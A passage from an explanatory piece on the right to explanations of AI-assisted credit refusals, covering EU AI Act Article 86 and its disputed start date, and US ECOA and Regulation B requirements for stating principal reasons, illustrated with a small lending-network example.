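The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the law firm COBALT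 includes creditworthiness assessment among them. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It mainly adds coverage of decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, since the GDPR right in the Austrian case concerns fully automated decisions.

A lender might satisfy Article 86 by explaining that a network produced a score, that an employee relied on it, and that high debt was the main reason for refusal. The article doesn't require an explanation of how the network computed the score, or evidence that the lender used the same program or gave the same treatment in other cases.

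The date Article 86 takes effect is open to dispute. Under *Article 113*, the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that amendments published in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. A refused borrower could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers directly to the Act's list of uses. A lender could answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

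In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored" and must include every principal reason. So, as under the EU ruling, a lender can't simply copy a language model's stated reasons into the refusal letter.

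The commentary allows more than one method for choosing the reasons. One method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. This works well for a traditional scorecard, which assigns points to each factor separately. A neural network may not have separate points to compare. In the three-unit lending network, for example, an extra unit of debt lowers some applicants' scores by one point and others' by two. Two reasonable methods could therefore rank an applicant's reasons differently.

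These notices give only limited information about mechanism, because they identify the main factors in one refusal but not the steps that combined them. The same Act addresses same treatment more directly by prohibiting lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and religion. Neither duty requires lenders to prove that the same program decided every application. In the three-unit network, the refused applicant (2, 5, 3) could receive an accurate letter saying that their debt was too high for their income, and never learn that branch 10 would have approved the same application.
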